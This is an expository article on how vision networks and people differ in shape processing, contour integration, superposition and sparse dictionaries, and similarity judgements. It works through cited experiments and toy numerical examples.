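People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into nine large tiles and rearranged them, but Baker and colleagues' participants named only 23% of the rearranged silhouettes. One tile of a photograph can contain a dog's whole face, which is enough to identify the dog wherever the tile appears. The silhouettes showed no faces, so people needed the arrangement of the parts.

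### Pictures that only the arrangement can explain

Psychologists call what people do with such pictures "configural processing". *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to integrate local parts into coherent global shapes.

Baker and another psychologist, James Elder, returned to the question with a larger set of animals in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (2022). They used a silhouette of each animal and a second version with the same local features in the wrong arrangement. They named these altered animals "Frankensteins" (Technology Networks, *"Frankenstein" Shapes Reveal How AI Sees the World Differently*). The rearrangement confused people but not the networks. Networks trained or designed to be more brain-like didn't process the arrangement either. None of the networks accurately predicted which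 individual pictures people would get right or wrong.

A weakness of this method is that a network may label a Frankenstein bear "bear" even if it detects that the parts are in the wrong places, because a classifier has no label for "badly assembled bear". A better test would arrange the same parts in two ways, each with a different correct label.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests whether networks use the arrangement of an image's parts to recognise what it shows. It uses pairs of pictures, made with an image generator, in which the same 16 square patches form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another. For example, one set of patches makes either a wolf or an elephant. A network that only registers which patches are present gives both pictures the same label, so it can't get both right.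 A network's score is how often it recognises both pictures in a pair.

Scores varied widely among 86 networks. The best were vision transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or on images paired with text, such as EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2. Networks trained only with labels scored lower, even when they were about as accurate on ordinary pictures. Attention is apparently not enough for a high score unless the training makes use of it.

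The high-scoring networks solved the anagrams by relating distant parts of the picture. When the researchers restricted the distance over which patches could exchange information through attention, these networks could no longer do the task. The test was needed because the patches have different neighbours in each arrangement, so a network might have solved the anagrams from the joins between adjacent patches alone.

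The networks with high scores also tended to resist noise better and to rely less on the background. These results rule out the claim that no current network uses global shape. They don't show that the networks use it as readily as people do, since the anagrams cover only nine categories.

### Joining up broken contours

People can recognise an object even when much of its outline is missing, as in a cartoon or a cave painting. They do this by perceiving short, aligned edges as parts of one continuous contour, a process called contour integration.

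Herzog and Schrimpf (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, broke the outlines of objects into fragments and tested how well 50 people and a set of neural networks could recognise them. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 1,038 networks and 12 object categories, including bananas and shovels. People were highly accurate even when little of the contour was present. Most of the networks barely did better than chance, and adding more of the contour helped them much less than it helped people.

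The networks that came close to human accuracy had learned from about 5 billion examples, nearly 4,000 times as many as in the standard ImageNet set. The size of the training set may not be the only reason for their accuracy. Networks trained on that much data are often larger too, and many learn from text as well as images, so it's hard to separate these causes by comparing existing networks.

The type of fragment also mattered. Fragments can be marks with no direction, such as dots, which show only where the contour runs, or short lines, which also show its direction. People recognised objects made of lines more readily than objects made of dots. Networks that shared this preference did better at the task, and the preference was stronger in networks with larger training sets. Herzog and Schrimpf also trained networks to integrate contours, which gave them a high shape bias. This is better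 evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed one ability and saw an effect on another.

Contour integration doesn't seem to need a special design. Convolutional networks trained only to recognise objects don't normally join separate edges into a contour, but they can learn to with further training, even without feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Early units detect single fragments, and a later unit could respond when several neighbouring fragments lie along the same smooth path. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 already do something similar over short distances, and later units, which cover wider areas, can link these short stretches into longer ones.

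Networks may be able to join up distant fragments, but most don't, perhaps because doing so would do little to reduce the loss on ImageNet. Photographs usually show unbroken outlines, along with plenty of texture and local shape. A collection of billions of images presumably contains many more sketches, logos and half-hidden objects, for which joining up fragments would help.

### Crosses inside a cat

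In an *iScience* study, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 newer networks that differed widely in design and training, as dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no visible outline. In a third type, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the details inside the object but removed the single large outline.

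No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes.

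The plain silhouettes are stronger evidence than the shapes filled with crosses. A cat filled with crosses also has conflicting cues, so Burgert and colleagues' objection applies to it. The small pattern covers the whole interior, and a field of fine crosses does look like chain mail. A black silhouette contains no competing pattern, so a network's failure on it can't come from a different cue inside the object.

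Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that silhouettes look very different from the photographs networks learn from, so a network might fail because the whole picture is unfamiliar. People have seen similar images, such as shadows and road signs, all their lives. Silhouettes also leave out much of an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that contours inside the object, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints.

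Overall, networks trained on images with text had success rates much closer to those of humans than conventional networks did. But according to dpa-AFX, they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted global shape or tested it alone. This seems to conflict with the results for CLIP, which came closest to people when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the tiles, and with the high anagram scores of EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2.

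The tests require different abilities, however. The shuffled photographs keep their colours and many recognisable parts. The anagrams are also detailed, and a patch can look like fur or an ear once the network has related it to the other patches. A silhouette has only an outline. A network might therefore be good at using the arrangement of detailed parts to interpret them, but still struggle when there are no details. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026), Biyu He thinks today's image-recognition models are by no means as human-like as people often assume.

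### Why a leg is harder than a spiral

Baker and colleagues give the ram's horn as an example of a local feature that can identify an animal. Its grey spiral is useful to a network that relies on local evidence because the horn occupies a small part of the photograph, and its colour and curve are both visible within that part. A random crop can leave out the legs and back and still include the whole horn. If someone cuts the picture into tiles and shuffles them, a horn that fits inside one tile is as easy to detect as before.

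Their other example is a flamingo's legs. Legs with a distinctive form can also be local features, and a network could easily learn a detector for long pink stalks with a knobbly joint. That detector would be as narrow as the separate detectors for cat legs and table legs in the earlier examples.

People count all of these as legs, although small patches of them have little in common. A table leg seen on its own could be mistaken for a banister or a chair arm. It is a leg partly because its top joins a larger body and its foot rests on the floor. To recognise legs in general, a network would have to relate a long, thin part to a body and a surface that may be far from it in the picture. The best networks on the anagram test can relate distant parts, so they may be able to recognise legs this way if their training rewards it.

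## Units that respond to several unrelated things

One unit in InceptionV1 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and the furry legs of cats, but not to other legs. The unit therefore splits the human category of legs and groups part of it with cars. However, the network may still represent legs and cars separately across a combination of units, in which case the mismatch with human categories comes from looking at one unit alone.

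### Separate triggers or one shared property

A unit that seems to respond to unrelated things may be responding to a property they share. Mu and Andreas's unit for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to respond to vertical rails. Someone might suspect a similar explanation for a unit that responds to both cats and cars, since a car seen from the front has two headlights and a grille roughly where a cat has two eyes and a mouth.

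Olah and colleagues reject the idea that one common property activates the unit. Feature visualisation produced images containing recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If one common property did activate the unit, the procedure should have produced that property, just as it kept producing curves for the curve detector. A face-like layout wouldn't explain the legs either. Still, the researchers judged these images by eye, so they could have missed a shared pattern that people can't see.

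InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from other things, so it can't have mixed them with dogs because it was unable to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves units for other purposes. A later layer can still work out which of the two is present, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They use the term superposition for storing more features than there are units.

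A unit can respond to several kinds of image without being polysemantic. Some units in InceptionV1 respond to dog heads facing either left or right, which people would count as one thing. Another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The faces and legs both belong to cats, so only its response to cars makes it polysemantic.

### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in tiny networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each network receives a list x, which gives the strength of every feature. It squeezes the list into a smaller number of units, h, and then tries to reconstruct it as x′:

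h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features. The units in h can have negative activations because the network replaces negative numbers with zero only in the reconstruction.

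Suppose such a network has two units and has to store three features:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legs | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Fur | 0 | −1 |

A picture of a table leg gives activations of 0.87 in unit 1 and 0.5 in unit 2, and a picture of a car front gives −0.87 and 0.5. The sign of unit 1 distinguishes the two pictures, but someone who recorded only unit 2 would get 0.5 both times and might conclude that the network can't distinguish table legs from car fronts.

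To read a feature back, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's row and adds the results. For the table leg, with b at 0, the readings are:

- legs: 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1
- car front: 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5
- fur: 0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5

(The first two are rounded.) The picture shows no car and no fur, so those readings should be 0. The two readings of −0.5 are interference, which arises because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the interference and leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

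Interference does harm when features appear together:

| Features in the picture | Activations | Legs reading | Car front reading | Fur reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legs | 0.87, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legs and car front | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Legs and fur | 0.87, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, each reading is half as strong as it should be. When all three are present, the activations cancel out and the network can't distinguish the picture from an empty one.

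The network could avoid this by giving legs and fur a unit each and ignoring car fronts. It would then make a squared error of 1 whenever a car front appeared. The better choice depends on how common the features are. If each one appears at full strength in a given share of pictures, independently of the others, the average errors are:

| Share of pictures with each feature | Error with three features in superposition | Error with car fronts ignored |
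| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Superposition causes little interference between rare features because they seldom occur together. Most things that could appear in a photograph are absent from any given one, so a vision network has many rare features to store.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks in which single units came to respond to several unrelated features. One network had five units for 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the five most important. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Networks that couldn't replace negative numbers with zero never stored more than five.

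For three equally rare and important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example. Five such features form a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, so replacing negative numbers with zero doesn't remove the interference between them. The network learns to subtract a small constant from each reading, which pushes weak interference below zero, and to lengthen its directions to make up for the amount subtracted.

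### Which features share a unit

The triangle would work poorly for real photographs, because legs and fur often appear together and every cat would produce readings of 0.5 for both. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, the networks tended to put those features at right angles. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. By this rule, legs would go at (1, 0), fur at (0, 1) and car fronts at (−1, 0). A cat would then produce the correct readings for legs and fur, and the only remaining problem would be a picture with both legs and a car front.

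In most layers of InceptionV1, activations can't be negative, so a single unit can't use its sign to distinguish legs from car fronts. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with this restriction. When features were common, many units responded to only one feature, and as features became rarer, more units responded to several. Both kinds could exist in the same network, which might be why InceptionV1 contains clean curve detectors as well as the cat and car unit.

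The theory only partly explains why the unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cats and the fronts of cars rarely appear in the same photograph, so combining them should cause few errors. Cat faces and cat legs often appear together, and the networks in the experiments kept such features separate when they had room. When short of room, the networks placed the features close together or merged them, and something similar may have happened with the cat faces and legs.

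Superposition offers another explanation of adversarial examples. In the triangle, adding a faint car front to a picture of a leg lowers the legs reading by half the amount added. Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with similar small changes and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension (1.5 in the triangle). Training against the attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. The researchers hesitate to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that many adversarial examples depend on patterns that predict labels, and those patterns would exist without superposition. Both causes could operate in the same network.

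Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks. They had a full list of features because they had invented the features themselves, and nobody has such a list for InceptionV1. The theory has still shaped later work. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference in a network's weights as a central issue for explaining the network's behaviour in general instead of its response to one example.

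### How a sparse dictionary finds directions

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. If they plotted the two activations from the triangle example for thousands of pictures, few of which contained more than one feature, the points would form three spokes, one each for legs, car fronts and fur. Points for stronger features would lie further from the centre. The researchers could find the three directions from the plot alone, without looking at the pictures.

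A sparse dictionary does this in spaces with too many dimensions to plot. For any image, a few of its directions, in the right amounts, should add up to the activations. A common loss for one image is

loss = ‖a − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|)

Here a is the list of activations, the columns of D are the k directions, z gives the amount of each direction, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the activations. The second charges for every amount used. (The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the amounts could shrink while the directions grew.)

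The table leg at (0.87, 0.5) shows how the second term favours the spokes. With the three spokes as the dictionary, an amount of 1 along the legs direction rebuilds the activations. With the two units themselves as the dictionary, the amounts are 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so the loss is lower with the spokes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to minimise a loss of this type. It learns both D and how to calculate z from a.

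The loss rewards any direction that is often absent and sometimes strong, whether or not people can recognise what it represents. A dictionary could therefore just as well contain a direction for grey spirals as one for legs.

### Testing dictionaries on people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find dictionary directions easier to recognise than units. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and an older technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. It searches for the matrices Z and D that minimise

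‖A − ZDᵀ‖

where each row of A holds the activations for one image, each row of Z holds the amounts for that image, and no number in Z or D may be negative. There is no charge for the amounts, but the ban on negative numbers tends to make them sparse, because one direction can't cancel out another. Colin and colleagues preferred this to a sparse autoencoder because activations in the layers they studied are never negative, whereas an autoencoder can learn directions that point where no activations exist.

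They chose 80 units from each network and matched every unit with a dictionary direction:

1. Find the 300 images that activate the unit most.
2. Learn a dictionary of ten directions from the whole layer's activations for those images.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a dictionary direction, and nine that activated it weakly. Two more images appeared between these sets, and the participant had to pick the one that belonged with the strongly activating set. Guessing would be right half the time. Each person did 40 trials, either all with units or all with directions. The researchers recruited 481 people over three experiments and analysed data from the 392 who passed their checks.

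The researchers noticed a flaw in their first experiment. If every strongly activating image shows a fish and every contrasting image shows a dog, a participant can choose the fish without working out whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. For the other two experiments, they picked contrasting images from the same or related ImageNet classes where they could. After looking through the trials, they thought this had only partly solved the problem.

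| Experiment | Correct with units | Correct with dictionary directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, original contrasts | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, related contrasts | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, related contrasts | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary directions were easier to recognise than units in every comparison. For ResNet50, the gap nearly doubled when participants could rely less on object class, which suggests that the original version of the task had made some units look more coherent than they were.

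The advantage also grew with depth. Participants did better with dictionary directions from later layers, with correlations between depth and performance of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Later layers may therefore be easier to interpret than they seem from their units, at least in these two networks.

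A direction could be easy to recognise and still have no influence on the network's answers. Colin and colleagues checked this by calculating how sensitive the answers were to small changes along each direction and in each unit. The directions mattered as much as the units in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. This partly meets Freiesleben's second condition, although removing a direction and measuring how the answers change would be a stronger test.

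ResNet50 seemed easier to understand than VGG16 when scored on dictionary directions (85.1% to 81.5%), although there was no significant difference between them when scored on units. ResNet50's directions were spread over more units than VGG16's, as we would expect if it relied more on superposition. Ranking networks by how readable their units are may therefore partly measure how they store features.

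In this test, participants only had to match images, not name what the images had in common. People shown a ram, a snail and a coil of wire could easily pick another grey spiral, so a grey-spiral direction would score well even though people have no everyday use for the category. Both conditions also used strongly activating images, but La Rosa and colleagues found that many units are less consistent at lower activations.

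### Directions that are still hard to name

Dictionaries for newer networks also contain directions that are hard to match with a human category. Examples include the "Elsewhere" features in *Into the Rabbit Hull* and the many directions in the middle of DINOv2 that responded to several dissimilar classes, a mixture that dictionaries are supposed to prevent.

A direction may be mixed like this for at least three reasons. The dictionary may have too few directions to give each feature its own. The classes may share a visible property that isn't reflected in their names, as the cradle and the fire escape did. Or the network may not represent the property in one place, in which case no dictionary can recover it as a single direction.

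### Fractured entangled representation

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured if the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent things from affecting one another.

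The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it for every position produces the whole image. Researchers can also plot any unit's activation at every position to see what that unit contributes.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and the site produced new ones using slightly altered copies of the networks that had drawn them. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the skull network, gave it random weights, and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same skull, which it did with a picture that looks identical to the original.

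The units behind the two skull images look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the retrained network, most units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output. Gradually changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, while changing a weight in the retrained network smeared the skull or broke its symmetry. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the retrained version the stem and the size of the apple tend to change together.

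Kumar and colleagues think the main cause is the order of learning. Symmetry arose in the skull's lineage long before anything looked like a face. A single unit can produce this symmetry by computing a bell-shaped curve of the horizontal position, which has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre. Anything the network builds from that unit alone is also symmetrical, so later changes tended to affect both eyes at once.

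The retrained network had the same kinds of unit available, but its training did not favor learning symmetry first. Its loss is the sum of the errors at all the pixels. The left and right eyes produce separate errors, and gradient descent adjusts whichever weights reduce each one. Two unrelated mechanisms for the two eyes give as low a loss as a shared one. Similarly, the classifier could learn cat legs and table legs separately without increasing its loss.

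### Could this also be the wrong axis?

The patchwork might be an effect of looking at single units. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most, and plotted those instead of the units. The plots were slightly more orderly than before, but still much less orderly than the Picbreeder network's. Second, they changed many weights together, along random directions, instead of one at a time. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the other skull still fell apart.

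This makes a simple rotation of the axes an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out superposition, because principal components are always at right angles to one another, unlike superposed features. In the triangle example, principal component analysis could return at most two directions for the three features. A sparse dictionary of the retrained network's activations would have been a better test.

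If a network stores a general leg feature in superposition, a dictionary should contain a single direction active for cats, horses and tables, but if the network has fractured the concept, even a very good dictionary should contain a separate direction for each one's legs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemantic units are probably consequences of fracture. But Elhage and colleagues' networks developed superposition even though their features were independent by design and there was no larger concept to break up, so fracture can't be the only cause.

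### From one skull to large models

A network that draws one picture is weak evidence for claims about large models. It never has to handle new examples, so learning that skulls in general are symmetrical would not improve its performance. An image classifier must handle thousands of legs in different positions, which makes reusing a mechanism more useful. Convolutional networks also apply the same edge detectors to both eyes automatically. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn a unified representation, and leave the experiment to future work.

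The comparison also favours Picbreeder because people chose which pictures to breed over many generations, and networks whose small changes looked meaningful to people would have had more appealing offspring. It isn't surprising that their weights control things people care about, such as a mouth or a stem. The skull shows that a network can have human-like parts, but the retrained skull provides only a few examples of what happens without human selection.

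For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. The language model GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator released in 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Either separate mechanisms for the same task or a single mechanism that works less reliably on unfamiliar material would explain these failures, and three attempts at each request can't distinguish the two. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that correct answers don't show that the underlying mechanism has become unified.

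InceptionV1 allows a more direct comparison because researchers have traced its connections. Its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads resemble the retrained network's separate representations of the two sides of the skull but, unlike them, join in a later layer.

Fracture seems to have practical effects in small networks. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared two kinds of network that compute y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some by hand, with one weight setting the slope on both sides, and trained the others by gradient descent. They then repeatedly trained each network on the right side only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. The hand-built networks preserved the left side substantially better, and Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage when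 the task was to draw pictures. However, a large enough jump in slope could break the symmetry of a hand-built network too.

Gradient descent may not have to produce fracture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second loss to ordinary training, intended to make a network's activation patterns as regular as those in Picbreeder. The paper reports better-organised representations in networks that draw Picbreeder images. A small transformer trained this way also learned a general method for division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, in far fewer training steps. Nobody has yet shown that such a loss would give an image classifier a general leg feature.

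Even a unified representation needn't match a human category. Lehman and Stanley point out that a V seen only between −1 and 1 could equally be part of a repeating zigzag. A network that learned the zigzag would be just as orderly but would extend the pattern differently. Similarly, a network could represent grey spirals once, separately from everything else, and still have a category that people don't use.

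### How much the wrong axis explains

The experiments with people can be used to estimate roughly how often participants missed the common pattern. If they always answered correctly when they recognised it and guessed otherwise, their score of 76.2% for ResNet50's units would mean that they missed it in about 48% of trials. The figure would be 30% for dictionary directions. For VGG16, it would fall from 46% for units to 37% for directions. Switching from units to directions would therefore reduce missed patterns by a bit more than a third for ResNet50 and about a fifth for VGG16.

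These fractions could be too low, because each dictionary had only ten directions and a better one might separate more features. They could also overstate how closely the features match human categories, since participants can recognise a pattern that fits no everyday category, and some will have chosen correctly from the class of object alone.

The wrong axis explains some strange features better than others. It can explain why one unit responds to both cat legs and car fronts, because the network may represent them in different directions that a dictionary can separate. It can't explain grey spirals, which would be just as far from everyday categories even if they had their own direction. Nor does it explain why a network might have one feature for cat legs and another for table legs. If both feed into a general leg feature in a later layer, researchers should be able to find a direction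 there that responds to both, and removing it should affect how the network handles both cats and tables. If no layer has such a direction, better dictionaries will describe the separate features more clearly but won't find a general one.

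## How people and networks judge which images belong together

Researchers can't tell from a list of a network's features how much each one counts when the network compares whole images. A network could have one clean direction for legs and another for grey spirals, and still place a ram nearer to a snail than to a ewe if spirals count for more. To compare how a network and people arrange images, researchers need a task that both can do.

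### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, which also shows which two the participant finds most alike. Other experiments ask people to rate the similarity of two images on a numerical scale, but one person may give a 4 and another a 6 to a pair they find equally similar. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that the odd-one-out task avoids this problem and works even if people can't consciously say how similar two things are.

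Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, from aardvarks to zucchini. People judge the photographs directly. An image classifier can't follow instructions, so researchers calculate its choice from its activations:

1. Record the representation of each of the three images at one layer.
2. For each pair, multiply the two activations of every unit together and add up the results. This sum is the dot product.
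3. Keep the pair with the largest dot product and reject the third image.

In the earlier toy layer, the grey-spiral and fleece units gave activations of 0.9 and 0.8 for the ram, 0.9 and 0 for the snail, and 0 and 0.8 for the ewe.

| Pair | Calculation | Dot product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ram and snail | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.81 |
| Ram and ewe | 0.9 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Snail and ewe | 0.9 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 | 0 |

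The network picks the ewe as the odd one out, whereas most people would pick the snail. As with distances, rescaling can reverse the result. For example, doubling the fleece activations would make the network pick the snail. Dot products also grow with the strength of the activations, so an image that strongly activates many units can score as similar to almost any other image.

Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Even a perfect model of human judgement would fall well short of 100%, because people often disagree. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) puts the ceiling for THINGS at about 67%.

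### A fox, a starfish and a cat

People and vision networks sometimes agree on which of three images is the odd one out. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both reliably pick the cake. But given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish and most networks pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, attribute the networks' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture. To test this plausible explanation directly, researchers could put the same starfish on a different background and check whether the networks still pair it with the fox.

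Lampinen and Greff chose the starfish triplet as an illustration. Broader evidence comes from Levels, a dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues built to compare people and networks on three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often people agreed with one another and how often networks, before any retraining on human judgements, agreed with the majority human choice.

| Images in the triplet | Networks | People |
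| --- | --- | --- |
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% |
| Three members of the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one class and one from another | 70.4–93.7% | 89.2% |

The networks did best when two images belonged to the same class. A classifier's training rewards it for giving two pictures of poodles the same label, but the loss doesn't require poodles to lie closer to fish than to rugs. On broadly different categories, a vision transformer trained to classify images scored lowest, barely above chance, and the self-supervised DINOv2 scored highest.

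In the transformer with the lowest score, the representations of lizards lay close to those of some plants and fruits. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this to shared texture, colour or background. They also measured how long people took to answer, because people usually take longer over difficult choices. For broadly different categories, the networks' uncertainty had little or no correlation with people's response times (−0.01 to 0.18). So the networks often disagreed with people's choices, and they were also uncertain about different triplets than people were.

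### What people and a network base their choices on

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties that cause disagreements between networks and people, which an agreement score doesn't show. They treated a network, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, as if it were another participant. The human data were 4.7 million existing judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects. For the network, the researchers used 13 photographs of each object, 24,102 in all, and simulated 20 million choices using dot products in the layer before its final scores.

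They analysed both sets of choices with a method called VICE, which *VICE* (2022) introduced. It describes each object by a list of weights, one for each of a set of dimensions such as "round" or "food-related". No weight can be negative, and the method favours lists in which most weights are zero. It searches for the weights that best predict the choices. If yᵢ, yⱼ and yₖ are the lists for three objects, the probability of pairing i with j and rejecting k is

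p = exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ·yₖ) + exp(yⱼ·yₖ)]

Here yᵢ·yⱼ is a dot product and exp(s) is e to the power s. If the ram, snail and ewe had the same numbers as in the toy layer, the formula would give a 44% probability of pairing the ram with the snail, 37% for the ram with the ewe and 19% for the snail with the ewe. The formula therefore allows for people who give different answers to the same triplet.

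VICE starts with 150 dimensions and removes those that matter for too few objects. It kept 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16, but the similar totals are little evidence that the dimensions match. The network's dimensions captured 84% of the variation in its similarities between images, and the human dimensions captured 83% of the variation in people's. Noise in people's choices limits how much variation any model could explain, and the human dimensions captured about 91% of that maximum.

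Two members of the laboratory then labeled each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Visual dimensions include "round" and "white". Semantic dimensions, such as "food-related", concern what an object is or what people know about it. The raters agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater decided the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed, while VGG-16 had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, and a separate check using a computer model of word meanings found a similar pattern.

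Some of VGG-16's visual dimensions represented basic shapes, such as round, box-like and tubular ones. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks can represent shape even when their answers depend on it less than people's do.

Across all pairs of objects, the human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55, so one set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80. But Mahner and colleagues needed 40 of the network's dimensions to capture 95% of the overall agreement, so it didn't come from just a few good matches.

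### An animal dimension that includes cages

One of VGG-16's dimensions appeared to represent animals. To check what such dimensions responded to, the researchers made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that raised a dimension's value, and used an image generator to create pictures that raised it as much as possible. They also changed an object's colour, shape or background to see whether the value changed as expected from the dimension's label. The results largely supported the labels.

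Researchers found the problem only when they compared the network's animal dimension with the human one, image by image. The human dimension had consistently high values for animals. The network's had very low values for some of those animals and high values for some things that weren't animals, including cages, mesh and natural objects. A dimension for string also included objects that weren't string-like but may have shared a thin, curved form. The researchers say in the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* that standard techniques would have missed the misplaced images.

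A dimension can seem to match a category but match it poorly. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of animals and 100 of other things. The 30 pictures with the highest values on the dimension all show animals. Another 30 animals and 25 pictures of cages and mesh have moderate values, and the other 40 animals have values near zero. Someone looking at the top pictures would label the dimension "animals", and a picture generated to raise the value would probably show an animal too. But the dimension misses 40% of the animals, and 29% of the pictures with moderate or high values show something else. Top images and visualisations have the same limits here as they do for single units, but the human data provide a standard for comparison.

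It isn't clear why the network's animal dimension includes cages and mesh. The network may have learned to associate bars with animals from photographs of caged animals, or the dimension may partly detect a fine, repeating texture that fur and scales share with wire. Either pattern could help a network classify images.

The animals missing from VGG-16's animal dimension are weaker evidence of a mismatch than the cages it includes. Mahner and colleagues compared each human dimension with the single network dimension that correlated with it most. If VGG-16 divides animals among several dimensions, perhaps one for furry mammals and another for sea creatures, each will omit many animals even though together they cover them all. This split would be like having separate features for cat legs and table legs, but it wouldn't explain why the animal dimension also included mesh.

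The researchers also tested which dimensions determined the choices by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the probabilities for each triplet. In many triplets, people and the network rejected the same image because of different dimensions. Given a guitar, an elephant and a chair, people might reject the elephant because it is an animal, while a network might reject it because it is grey and wrinkled. A network can therefore agree with people on a triplet without using the same categories. Semantic dimensions dominated people's choices even more than they dominated the list of dimensions.

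### Human-like dimensions in language models

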